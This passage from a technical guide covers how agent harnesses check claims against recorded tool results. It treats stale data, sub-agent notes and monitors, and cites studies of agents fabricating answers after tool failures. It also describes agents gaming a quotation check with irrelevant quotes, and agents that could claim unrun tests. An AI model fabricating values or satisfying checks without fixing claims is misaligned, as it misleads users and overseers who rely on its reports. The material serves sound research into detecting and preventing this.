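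The system never calls a model to compress the context, which Semenov and Dorofeev argue rules out hallucinations caused by compression. Removing text with code can't introduce hallucinations, but the agent writes a description of what it learned at the end of each exploration, and the code keeps only that description. Like any other summary, it can contain an unsupported claim such as "up 3%".

In one reported session of 89 tasks and 80 million tokens, accuracy was no worse than when each task had its own session. Old material therefore did no measurable harm, but we can't conclude that useful findings survived, because the separate sessions did just as well without any earlier history.

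When tool results serve as evidence, replacing an old one with a placeholder is safer than summarizing it. The placeholder takes up little space, and an agent that reads "old result cleared" can see that it doesn't have the text. A harness can therefore clear large results first and compact the context only when clearing no longer frees enough room.

### Notes from sub-agents

In a large research system, sub-agents often read the pages and return notes, which a main agent, the orchestrator, turns into a report. The orchestrator may never see a page, so it is in the same position as an agent after compaction, except that another model wrote the summary.

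*Who is the Agent to Blame?* measures the errors at each stage in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. A judge model compared sampled sentences from each agent with that agent's input. A sentence counted as an error if the input didn't fully support it or if its citations were missing or incomplete. For extracted snippets, the judge used an easier test and checked only whether the source document supported the whole snippet.

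| Text | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Search summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researchers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

About 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researchers were statements that the input didn't fully support, and the rest were citation errors. The unsupported statements made up 56% of the sampled sentences, and not all of them were necessarily false, so the 70.8% figure isn't the share of notes that were false. The judge was also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. Even allowing generously for the judge's errors, a harness could not sensibly use these notes as evidence.

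Only 0.9% of the sampled search summaries from MS-Agent contained a mistake, a lower rate than among its snippets, although a small model, GPT-5 nano, wrote them. Each summary covered a single document, whereas AI-Q's search summaries combined all the documents that a query returned. A model can evidently summarise one page well. The rule against using summaries as evidence still applies, because the harness can't identify the inaccurate ones from their text alone.

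The study also traced errors in the final reports back to the agent that introduced them. In AI-Q, it attributed 84.7% to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researchers, even though the table shows that the researchers made more than twice as many mistakes. The results differ partly because the orchestrator doesn't use every note, and partly because the tracing works back from the final report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If a researcher invented a figure and the orchestrator then attached the wrong citation to it, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and doesn't count the invented figure.

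Most of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and about 30% were unsupported statements. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the identifiers of the reporter's notes instead of the source documents. A harness can catch that mistake by looking up each cited identifier and rejecting any that belongs to model-written text.

The study then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with snippets from the pages they had cited. The other kept the notes and told the orchestrator not to use anything without a citation.

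| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

The gains in recall are uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of three to four percentage points. The rise in precision from 87.6% to 94.1% is more convincing. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised recall about as much as replacing the notes did, so a developer might try the added sentence first.

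Sub-agents and the orchestrator should share one evidence record. A sub-agent can then return "third-quarter revenue, see R1" along with its notes, and the orchestrator can reopen result R1 before giving a figure. The orchestrator can still use the notes to plan the report and decide which results to read.

### Tracing a claim back through the notes

Sometimes the identifiers have already been lost, and a developer has only a report and the intermediate texts. Microsoft's *VeriTrail* describes a research method for tracing a claim back through these texts to the source.

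1. A model splits the final report into claims.
2. For each claim, code finds the texts that the report was written from and gives every sentence an identifier.
3. A model selects the identifiers of the sentences that bear on the claim. Code discards any identifier that doesn't exist and fetches the sentences for the rest.
4. A model decides whether the sentences fully support the claim.
5. If they do, the method repeats steps 2 to 4 on the texts behind those sentences, until it reaches the source.

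In one example, a report mentioned legislative efforts to reduce the cost of diabetes supplies in the United States. The method traced this claim through three intermediate texts to a quote in a news article about a North Carolina proposal to cap the price of insulin. The trace shows how one state's proposal became a general statement about the country.

Another report stated that problems with repairing electric car batteries contributed to weak car sales in China. An intermediate answer had said only that such problems "may also contribute", and the texts behind it didn't support the claim either. The method stopped after two failures in a row and traced the error to the final answer.

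VeriTrail correctly uses intermediate texts to trace claims back to the source. A claim passes only when the trace reaches the original text, but it can fail sooner. If the notes omit a fact from the source, the method may reject a claim that the source supports. The developer can make this less likely by requiring more failures in a row before the method stops, but this takes more model calls.

Microsoft reports that the method detected unsupported claims better than several standard approaches in tests on novels and news articles. A harness that keeps its identifiers can usually compare the claim directly with R1 without following the trail. Tracing is most useful for finding which stage of a system needs repair.

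### Whether it pays to keep the originals

The best evidence against all this effort comes from Salle and colleagues, who tested five ways of managing context with strong models on long tasks, including reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. In one of the five, the harness saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and gave the agent its location. The agents did no better than with plain summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper-reproduction tasks fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

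The study covers only a few tasks from each benchmark, but it is evidence against expecting an agent to perform better simply because its history is on disk. The agent may not open the file, or may waste effort searching a huge one. These are reasons to give it a list of results and a tool that returns single passages, and to have the harness require it to reopen results where it matters.

The finding is much weaker evidence about honest reporting, because the benchmarks score the code and models that the agents produce, and no one grades what the agents say about their work. An agent that rebuilt a program perfectly would get the same score even if it claimed to have run tests that it never ran, and an agent that failed the task would get no credit for reporting the failure accurately.

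Salle and colleagues supply good evidence of this gap themselves. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the first summary dropped about one of three rules against cheating on average, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. For the two models with the largest context windows whose results were informative, more frequent compaction made no clear difference to the scores. So a summary can lose something important without affecting task success. (The lost rules didn't explain why agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.)

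Slipstream and CompAct-Bench also measure whether the agent completes the task. A direct test of reopening would compare reports the same agent writes with and without it, counting how many claims in each are supported by the recorded results. The AI-Q experiment comes closest to this, and its results favour original text, but not by much.

If a report cites 25 results of 5,000 tokens each, reopening them all would add 125,000 tokens to the context. That is enough to trigger Anthropic's default clearing again, which would remove most of them before the agent had finished writing. Returning one passage of about 200 tokens from each result would add only 5,000. The harness should add these passages at the end of the context, because restoring them to their old positions would change the earlier text and the provider could no longer reuse its cached work on it.

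Many checks can run without the agent reopening any tool results. Code can search the record for quotations and values without using any of the model's context, and a support judge can receive the claim and passage in a separate call. The agent can therefore write general statements from its notes, and the harness can compare them with the original results afterwards. The agent should reopen the original result before writing a quotation or exact figure, because looking up 200 tokens takes less work than rewriting the paragraph after a failed check.

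## Results that have gone out of date

When an agent reopens R1 from the evidence record, it gets the page as it stood at 10:02. Suppose the company corrects the announcement at 14:00, and the agent delivers its report at 15:00. The page now reads:

> Revenue for the third quarter was $4.79 million, down 4% from $4.97 million a year earlier.

The quotation in claim (a) still passes the containment check, because the harness searches R1. But a draft that gives $4.82 million as the company's revenue is now wrong. Claim (c) is also wrong, because the fall is now $180,000 instead of $150,000.

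A result is more likely to be stale the more time passes between the agent reading it and making a claim or acting on it, and the faster the source changes. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives a strict definition, under which a result in the model's context is stale if reading the same source again would return something different. At 13:59, R1 was almost four hours old but still current. Two minutes later it was stale, although nothing in the record had changed.

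That definition covers only results still in the context. After compaction, a summary can keep an old figure but drop the result it came from, so the harness should date each claim by when its tool result was returned, or by the source's own date if it has one. An exchange rate published yesterday at 16:00 was 18 hours old when the agent fetched it at 10:02 today.

Statements about the past don't expire in this way. "At 10:02, the announcement gave revenue as $4.82 million" will still be true next year.

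### Four ways to handle an old result

| Procedure | What the harness does | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | Rejects a result older than the limit for its tool | Repeat calls for results that haven't changed | Changes within the limit |
| Version mark | Compares the source's current mark with the recorded one | A small request, or a full read to compute a hash | Changes in sources without a reliable mark |
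| Fresh read | Reads the source again just before an irreversible action | A full call and some delay | Changes after that read |
| "As of" time | States in the answer when the agent read the source | A few words | Everything, since the figure may still be old |

A version mark can be a file's modification time, a hash of its contents, or an entity tag, which is an identifier that a web server may send with a page. The modification time takes the least work to check, but it also changes when someone saves a file without altering it. A hash changes only with the contents, but computing it requires the full text. Not every server provides an entity tag, but when one does, the harness can ask it to send the page again only if the tag has changed.

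On web pages, a new advertisement is enough to change the hash, so the harness can instead search the new text for the passage the draft relies on. If the passage is gone, the harness reruns its checks on every claim that cites R1. If the passage is still there, it may still be out of date, because the company could have left the old sentence in place and added "Correction: revenue was $4.79 million" underneath. For important claims, the harness should therefore send any new text near the passage to the support check.

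Code should insert the "as of" time from the evidence record, because a model may write the time of its answer instead. The draft also has to avoid words that contradict that time, such as "current" in "The company's current revenue figure, as of 10:02, is $4.82 million".

### Working out an expiry time

Suppose an agent compares hotel prices, and each price changes on average once every ten hours, at random moments. The chance that a price has changed after *t* hours is then:

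> 1 − e^(−t/10)

If the developer accepts a 2% chance that a price is outdated when it reaches the age limit, the limit is −10 × ln(0.98) = 0.202 hours, or about 12 minutes. If the agent uses prices of all ages up to the limit equally often, the average risk is about half as high, so a developer who wants an average risk of 2% could allow about 24 minutes.

The number of prices in the answer matters more. If an answer contains 20 prices, each 12 minutes old, there is a 33% chance that at least one is outdated (1 − 0.98²⁰), assuming the prices change independently. Reducing that to 2% would require limiting the age of each price to 36 seconds. With a limit that short, the harness may as well fetch all the prices again just before it sends the answer.

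The developer can estimate the rate of change by fetching a sample of prices every hour. If 114 of 1,200 prices differ from an hour earlier, the rate is −ln(1 − 114/1,200), or about 0.1 changes per price per hour. This estimate misses any price that changed and then changed back within the hour.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is often wrong. Share prices hardly move while the exchange is closed, and companies probably correct most errors soon after publication. Some changes are scheduled. The company will publish its annual results in February, so the claim "revenue in the latest quarter was $4.82 million" should expire then, however recently the agent read R1.

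### Leaving the decision to the model

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether 18 models can judge for themselves when to call a tool again. Its dataset, TicToc, contains conversations in 76 scenarios. Each conversation ends with a question that an earlier tool result could answer, and has three versions with different time gaps before that question. The gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours for stock prices, and three minutes, three days and three months for tax rules.

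At least five people judged each version and chose between a new call and an answer from the earlier result. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. People wanted a new call in 1,112 of them and a direct answer in 1,904. The score is the average of two rates:

> score = ½ × (share of the 1,112 where the model called + share of the 1,904 where it didn't)

A model that always calls gets 50%, and so does one that never calls.

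Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, which is partly unavoidable because the three versions of a conversation then look identical. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Timestamps made most models call tools more often in both groups, so they relied on old results less often but also repeated more calls needlessly.

Stating the elapsed time in the prompt improved scores by 4% at most, and for most models not at all, so the difficulty wasn't subtracting one time from another. The reasoning that Qwen3 models wrote before answering contained a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when a similar amount of time had passed, which suggests they were responding to the number of messages rather than the elapsed time.

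A general reminder to consider the elapsed time helped little. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few other models. Training on the human preferences worked much better. All five open models that Cheng and colleagues trained, each with at most eight billion parameters, improved greatly on scenarios kept out of the training data.

The study measures agreement with people's expectations, so a model could lose points for repeating a call that would have returned a new value. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a harness can already compute the exact age of a result and compare it with a limit, so there is little reason to leave this check to the model.

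### Files that change while an agent is working

Coding agents share files with developers and other agents. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent reads a shop's settings, which offer free shipping on orders of $100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to $50. Suppose the agent now tries to change it to $80. An edit tool can apply three rules.

- **Require a read.** The tool rejects the edit unless the agent has read the file during this run. This prevents blind edits, but here the agent has read the file.
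- **Require the old text.** The agent has to supply the text it wants to replace. The tool looks for a threshold of 100, doesn't find it and rejects the edit. It would miss a change elsewhere in the file, such as a new line that converts all amounts to cents.
- **Require the same version.** The tool compares the file's hash with the one from the agent's last read. This catches both changes, but it also rejects the edit if someone has only corrected a comment.

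The agent's own edits change the hash too, so the harness has to store the new hash after each edit. If a formatting program then rewrites the file, the next edit fails until the agent reads the file again.

These rules protect the file but not the agent's answers. If a user asks whether a $60 order ships free, the agent can answer "no" from the old text without calling the edit tool.

Liu and colleagues' system, Concord, corrects the context instead. It links each result to its file and watches the file for changes. After a small change, it replaces the old text in the context with the new text. After a large one, it removes the old text and makes the agent read the file again.

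Liu and colleagues tested Concord on 40 questions about sets of documents. The agent read a document with an altered fact, and a program restored the original immediately afterwards. The correct answer was the one in the restored document.

| What happened after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 13,000 |
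| The agent received an alert | 26 | 23 | 31 | 13,800 |
| The agent had to view the changes | 36 | 31 | 38 | 22,000 |
| Concord repaired the context | 40 | 40 | 40 | 11,800 |

Alerts failed mainly because agents didn't act on them. GLM 5.2 answered 17 of 18 questions correctly when it reread the file after the alert, and 6 of 22 when it didn't.

The perfect scores are weak evidence of performance in ordinary use, because every question involved a change that mattered and Concord detected only changes made through one editing tool. The questions came from a public dataset, so the models may also have memorized some of the original answers. Concord doesn't correct summaries or plans that the agent has already written from the old text.

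A harness that repairs its context this way should leave existing entries in the evidence record unchanged and add the new text as a separate entry, say R9, with its own time. If it replaced R1 with the corrected page, a quotation the agent copied correctly that morning would fail the containment check, and nobody could tell that it had been accurate.

### The gap between checking and acting

If the harness compares versions and then writes, someone else can still change the source in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The system that holds the data can prevent it by doing the check and the write in a single step. For example, a database can update a record only if its version is still 17, and a web server can reject a write if the entity tag sent with it no longer matches.

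In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared such checks on 16 operations, including deleting a file and granting someone access. They introduced a change just before each write. Some changes, such as withdrawing an approval, made the operation unsafe, while others, such as updating an audit note, were harmless.

| Check | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
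|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Same version, checked as part of the write | 0% | 80% |
| Required conditions, checked as part of the write | 0% | 0% |

The separate check stopped none of the harmful changes, which made up 1,600 of the 3,520 trials (45.5%). The test was designed to produce this result. When changes arrived at random times, a separate check let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, while up to 66% of attempts without one were unsafe. A separate check is therefore well worth having if code runs it immediately before the write.

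The gap between checking a result and acting on it is much longer if a model has to choose the action in between. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that a browser agent may take seconds to choose its next click, and that web pages offer no way to check and click in one step. After the agent has chosen, the harness can at least shorten the gap by comparing the price on the page with the one the agent saw, but the price could still change before the click.

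The last two rows of the table differ in what counts as a relevant change. A version check would reject "revenue was about $4.8 million" after the correction to $4.79 million, although the statement is still right. Checking conditions avoids this, but the developer has to think of every condition. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, such as a new job that had started to use a file marked for deletion. The condition check missed all five, while the version check caught three and missed the two in which the change was stored elsewhere. For an action that can't be undone, the extra false alarms from a version check may be worth accepting.

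The harness should supply the version number itself. When models supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown. If it wrote 18 instead of 17, and a harmful change had just raised the version to 18, the check passed.

After blocking a write, the harness also has to tell the agent why. Agents retried the unsafe write in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of the data, but in only 1.6% when they were given the current data and the exact condition that had failed. These experiments used small open models and invented workloads, so the rates may differ for a stronger agent.

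Even a new read can return old data. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes systems in which an action succeeds but the next read still shows the earlier state, because the update hasn't reached every copy of the data. An agent that books a room and then finds no booking should wait and check again before booking a second one.

### Old results in plans and memories

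An agent can also keep following a plan after the facts behind it have changed. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 simulated tasks in which something changes partway through, such as the price of a flight the agent is about to buy. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of the tasks.

Hui and colleagues describe acting on an outdated state as a dominant cause of failure. Agents kept to the original plan and repeated the same calls with similar arguments instead of checking what had changed. They also misunderstood why a call had failed, or stopped before confirming that their new plan had worked. The study doesn't count how often agents acted on an outdated state, so the other 64.61% is not a measure of staleness.

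Hui and colleagues then edited the example runs used to train a small model, so that the agent in them worked out what had gone wrong, refreshed its information and checked the final state. Training on the edited runs instead of the originals raised the success rate from 23.1% to 25.1% and cut the average number of calls per task from 32.7 to 15.3, even with the added checks. We can't tell how much of this came from refreshing, because the edits changed all three habits at once.

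Long-term memory carries results from one session to the next, so a record may be weeks old when the agent uses it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on tasks that depended on facts from earlier sessions, such as a customer's address or an agreed refund. In the customer-support tasks, they made 30% of the memory records stale. The success rate fell by 25 percentage points with a memory that combined a fact store and a text search, and by 20 points with the fact store alone. Only the larger drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

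They also tested facts that the user had revised in a later session.

| Type of memory | Success on revised facts |
|---|---|
| Search for similar text | 30–95% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 70–100% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 80–100% |

The ranges cover three models and three kinds of task. The search did badly because it returned the old and new values together without showing which was newer. In one set of runs, the retrieved text included the latest value 55 times, and the agent acted on it 30 times. Summaries did well because the model kept the latest value each time it rewrote them. They are therefore useful as memory, but they are not evidence of what a tool returned.

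A harness can get much of the benefit of overwriting a result without losing the old one. It can mark R1 as "replaced by R9", give the agent R9 by default, and keep R1 for checking earlier drafts. Mishra and Mishra didn't test this, but they suggest showing agents the source and date of each memory.

Another option is to have the model list the values that currently apply, with their sources, before each tool call. OODA-Tool, which Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From State to Action*, does this as the first of four steps. It raised task success by 4.5 to 7.0 percentage points over models trained to call tools directly, but took 2.36 times as long for the one model size with a reported latency. The gain covers all kinds of mistakes, not only those caused by stale values.

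### Fetching again or checking the record

Searching R1 shows whether the agent reported what it read, while fetching the page again shows whether the source still contains it. The two checks can give different results at 15:00 because the page may have changed since the agent read it.

| Revenue in the draft | In R1 (10:02) | In R9 (15:00) | What the harness should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.97 million a year earlier | Yes | Yes | Grounded and still current |
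| $4.82 million | Yes | No | The agent copied it correctly, but the source has changed |
| $4.79 million, citing R1 | No | Yes | Current, but the agent didn't get it from R1 |
| $4.28 million | No | No | Ungrounded |

In the third row, the agent may have copied the previous year's $4.97 million with two digits swapped and happened to produce the corrected figure. A harness that checked only the live page would pass that claim. In the second row, it would count the company's correction as the agent's error. This can happen when a benchmark fetches cited pages after a run has ended. The record is therefore the right text to check against when judging an agent's honesty, comparing two models or investigating a complaint about last month's report.

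A user who is about to act on an answer needs both checks. The harness first compares the draft with R1, then fetches the page again if R1 has expired or the action is irreversible. If the figure has changed, the agent should see R9 and rewrite every sentence that depended on R1, including the $150,000 difference and the word "slightly" if it no longer fits a 4% fall.

A page can return different text even when the facts haven't changed. A site may show different prices to visitors in different countries, or replace an article with a subscription notice. If the page can't be read, the harness can still report the recorded figure with the time it was recorded, but it should not present the figure as current.

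The harness should repeat only calls that read data. To check whether a payment went through, it should look up the payment, because repeating the original call could charge the customer twice.

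## Handling failed checks and measuring the checker

A stale figure is one of the easier failures to handle, because the agent can usually get the right one by reading the source again. It can also correct a misquoted figure in one step, such as "$4.92 million" where R1 has "$4.82 million". But if the agent claims that the company expects a recovery and nothing in the record supports that, rewording the claim won't fix it.

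| Why the claim failed | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation or value differs slightly from its source | "$4.92 million" for "$4.82 million" | Return the reason and allow one revision |
| The agent wrote from notes or an old result | "Revenue grew 3%", copied from a faulty summary | Reopen the source, then rewrite the sentence |
| The wording differs but the meaning may not | "Third-quarter revenue was $4.82 million", in quotation marks | Remove the quotation marks |
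| Nothing in the record supports the claim | "The company expects a recovery" | Drop the claim |
| The tools didn't supply a value that the task requires | Last year's revenue, when the fetch failed | Abstain and give the reason |
| The checks can't settle it, or a mistake would be costly | A payment to an account number that two sources give differently | Pass it to a person |

Removing the quotation marks turns the sentence into a paraphrase, which then has to pass the support check. This fix doesn't suit a contract clause or a medical instruction, where the reader needs the exact words.

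Dropping a claim can leave other sentences without a basis. If the dropped claim reported a recovery, a later sentence such as "This recovery should lift the share price" must be removed too. The harness should therefore have the model rewrite the paragraph and then check all of it again. If the dropped claim was the answer to the user's question, the agent should tell the user that it found no evidence.

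When a person has to decide, the harness should show them the claim, the cited passage with a few sentences around it, and the reason the check failed. Otherwise they have to repeat the agent's search.

### Why the agent should get only one revision

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that lets the agent revise its answer once after a veto. If the monitor vetoes a correct answer, the agent can submit it again.

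Letting the agent retry after a failed check makes an ungrounded claim more likely to pass. Suppose a check misses 10% of ungrounded claims, and the agent submits a new ungrounded version each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 19% after two attempts and 65% after ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The real chance may be higher, because the agent learns something from each rejection. After the message "quotation not found", it can attach a sentence that does occur in R1 but has nothing to do with the claim. The containment check then passes, though the claim is still unsupported. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because any quotation from R1 fixes the reported error, and an irrelevant one is easier to find than a relevant one. If a developer then trains the model on runs that passed, the training rewards relevant and irrelevant quotations equally, and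 the model can keep attaching irrelevant ones in later runs.

After a revision, the harness should repeat every check, including the support check. It can also log both versions of the sentence. If many revisions change only the quotation, the developer should suspect that the agent is satisfying the check without fixing the claim.

### What agents do when a tool fails

Many ungrounded claims start when a tool returns an error or only part of the data. To study these cases, Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment called RetryRealistic, with real files and permissions, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted shell. Each of its 30 tasks needs two to seven tool calls and has an alternative route to the answer.

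Software made a chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up on half of the retries, while the other faults were permanent. Four agents each completed 525 faulted runs. A judge model compared every final answer with the known correct one.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
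| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

A fabricated answer asserts a wrong or unsupported value. "Honest failure" is a slightly generous term because it also covers runs in which the agent gave no answer. Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent's accuracy does not reliably predict how it behaves when it fails.

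The type of fault explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the choice of agent did.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
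| Program exited with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial results may be too low. Of the 324 runs in that row, the fault never occurred in 17 and changed nothing in another 84, for example because the tool had returned a single row. If all the fabrications came from the remaining 223 runs, agents fabricated in about 56% of them.

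When a fault cut or corrupted the data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. They accepted the damaged data as valid and built an answer on it, which Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion. The results point against the explanation that agents invent answers because repeated retries confuse them. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the second group includes the truncated results, which show no error to retry.

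A further experiment gives better evidence because it varied only the content the tool returned, at the same point in the same 27 tasks. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. The returned content must therefore have caused the difference in fabrication rates.

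The monitor's instructions include a sensible rule for each class of fault:

- After a timeout or a locked database, retry once or twice, then switch to another source or report the failure.
- After a denial, don't retry. Use another source or report that the data is unavailable.
- If a file is missing, list the folder to find its correct name.
- If data is malformed or partial, retry once, then treat it as unavailable.

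### The four-stage monitor

Once an error has appeared, the monitor uses a second model to review each further step. This model can send the agent up to five instructions per run, for example to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor puts the answer through four stages.

1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and vetoes it if none of them occurs in any tool output.
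2. **Surface.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. **Recomputation.** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code calculates it from the retrieved rows and vetoes an answer that doesn't match. This stage runs before any veto for grounding.
4. **Drift.** A model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

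Kaynar and colleagues also tested a "code-only" version without the drift check.

| Outcome | No monitor | Code-only | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

With the full monitor, fabrication fell for every agent. The share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for the smaller Llama model and from 33% to 55% for the larger one, but fell by 5.7 points for Claude Haiku. Part of that loss may come from the recomputation stage, which misread some tasks and rejected correct answers.

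Some of these gains may come from the model that supervised the agents' steps rather than from the checks on the final answer. That model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was stronger than any of the agents, and its instructions could have helped a weak agent find the answer. The code-only version seems to have kept this supervision, despite its name. Supervision also accounts for most of the cost, averaging 6.4 model calls per run alongside the agent's own 11 steps.

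The monitor did little to reduce fabrication when tools returned truncated data. The full version lowered the rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and with the code-only version it was 40.7%. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data, because it responds only to errors and a truncated result doesn't show one. Acting earlier wouldn't have been enough, because an answer computed correctly from half the rows is still grounded in what the tool returned.

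The harness needs the coverage field to detect missing rows. If any are missing, code can reject "all rows" or "the total" in any claim based on the result. The agent then has to fetch the missing rows or limit its claim to the rows it received.

The early version of the monitor, which left the veto to a model, failed for a different reason. It rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones because the model had no way to verify them. In the final version, the prompt for the drift check tells the model that code has already verified the numbers and that it shouldn't judge fabrication or arithmetic. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, that divides the work similarly. Code first inspects the state of the test environment, and if it finds a requirement unmet, a model can't overrule that finding.

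### Telling the agent that its data is bad

Kaynar and colleagues tested a simple honesty instruction that told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, with correct answers almost unchanged at 44.9%. The instruction helped most when the tool reported an error. After a denied permission, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. It didn't help with partial results, where fabrication went from 38% to 40%, because an agent can't report missing rows it hasn't noticed. Reasoning before acting seems to help agents notice, since fabrication rose to 25.6% when they had to act without it.

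A more specific instruction worked better for Sethi and colleagues. Their model had to begin each answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. The prompt listed what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted values and unreadable text.

| Instruction | Answers with a false value or a false excuse |
|---|---|
| Base the answer on the tool's value | 14.10% |
| The same, plus an instruction to verify the result | 6.54% |
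| Verify the result, with no instruction to rely on it | 4.51% |
| Base the answer on the tool's value, plus the status line | 0.87% |

The status line improved 92 of the 688 tasks and made one worse. It also helped when Sethi and colleagues added it to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, although the rates stayed between 3.6% and 6.1%. Code can read the line without a model. A missing line is also a warning, because nearly half of the answers that left it out contained a fabrication.

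However, every tool result in this experiment was unusable. A model that wrote FAILED every time would have scored perfectly, so the experiment can't show how often the line makes a model reject good data. Developers should test the same prompt with working tools before relying on it. The line may also do little when a table is missing half its rows, because that gap is harder to notice than the ones in this test, where the truncated results stopped before the requested value.

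A harness can also turn a silent failure into an explicit one before the model reads it. For example, if a tool returns "[REDACTED]" with the status "ok", the harness can replace that result with an error message. Sethi and colleagues propose this but didn't test it. The experiment in which tools returned either misleading data or a plain denial suggests that it would work.

### What error rates mean for the user

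A check can fail a grounded claim (a false rejection) or pass an ungrounded one (a false acceptance). Suppose a check rejects 90% of ungrounded claims and 5% of grounded ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims from a careless agent and 1,000 from a careful one.

| | 10% ungrounded | 2% ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded claims | 100 | 20 |
| Ungrounded claims flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Ungrounded claims passed | 10 | 2 |
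| Grounded claims | 900 | 980 |
| Grounded claims flagged | 45 | 49 |
| All flagged claims | 135 | 67 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 27% |
| Ungrounded share of passed claims | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The check is equally good in both columns, but nearly three quarters of its flags on the careful agent are false alarms. A team that upgrades its model may conclude that the checker has broken when the agent has improved. The false rejection rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8% for half of the flags to be right at 2%.

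These numbers should affect how the harness responds to flagged claims. Dropping every flagged claim from the careless agent's reports removes two bad claims for each good one. With the careful agent, it removes almost three good claims for each bad one, so it is better to request a revision or have a person decide.

Blocking a whole report because one claim failed is rarely practical. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of grounded claims and its errors are independent, the chance that a report with 50 grounded claims passes without a false alarm is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

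### Building a test set

A developer can't calculate any of this without measuring the check on claims whose status is known.

1. Collect real transcripts together with their evidence records.
2. Have people label each claim by comparing it with the record.
3. Copy some of the grounded claims and plant one error in each copy. Keep the originals as clean controls.
4. Run the check on all the claims without showing it the labels.
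5. Count false acceptances for each type of error, and false rejections for each type of claim.

Counting by type matters because the mix of errors in a test seldom matches the mix in real use. In this invented example, the developer plants 40 errors of each type.

| Planted error | Caught | Share of the agent's real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Changed digit | 40 of 40 | 10% |
| Invented call | 40 of 40 | 10% |
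| Reversed direction | 32 of 40 | 20% |
| Overstated conclusion | 16 of 40 | 60% |

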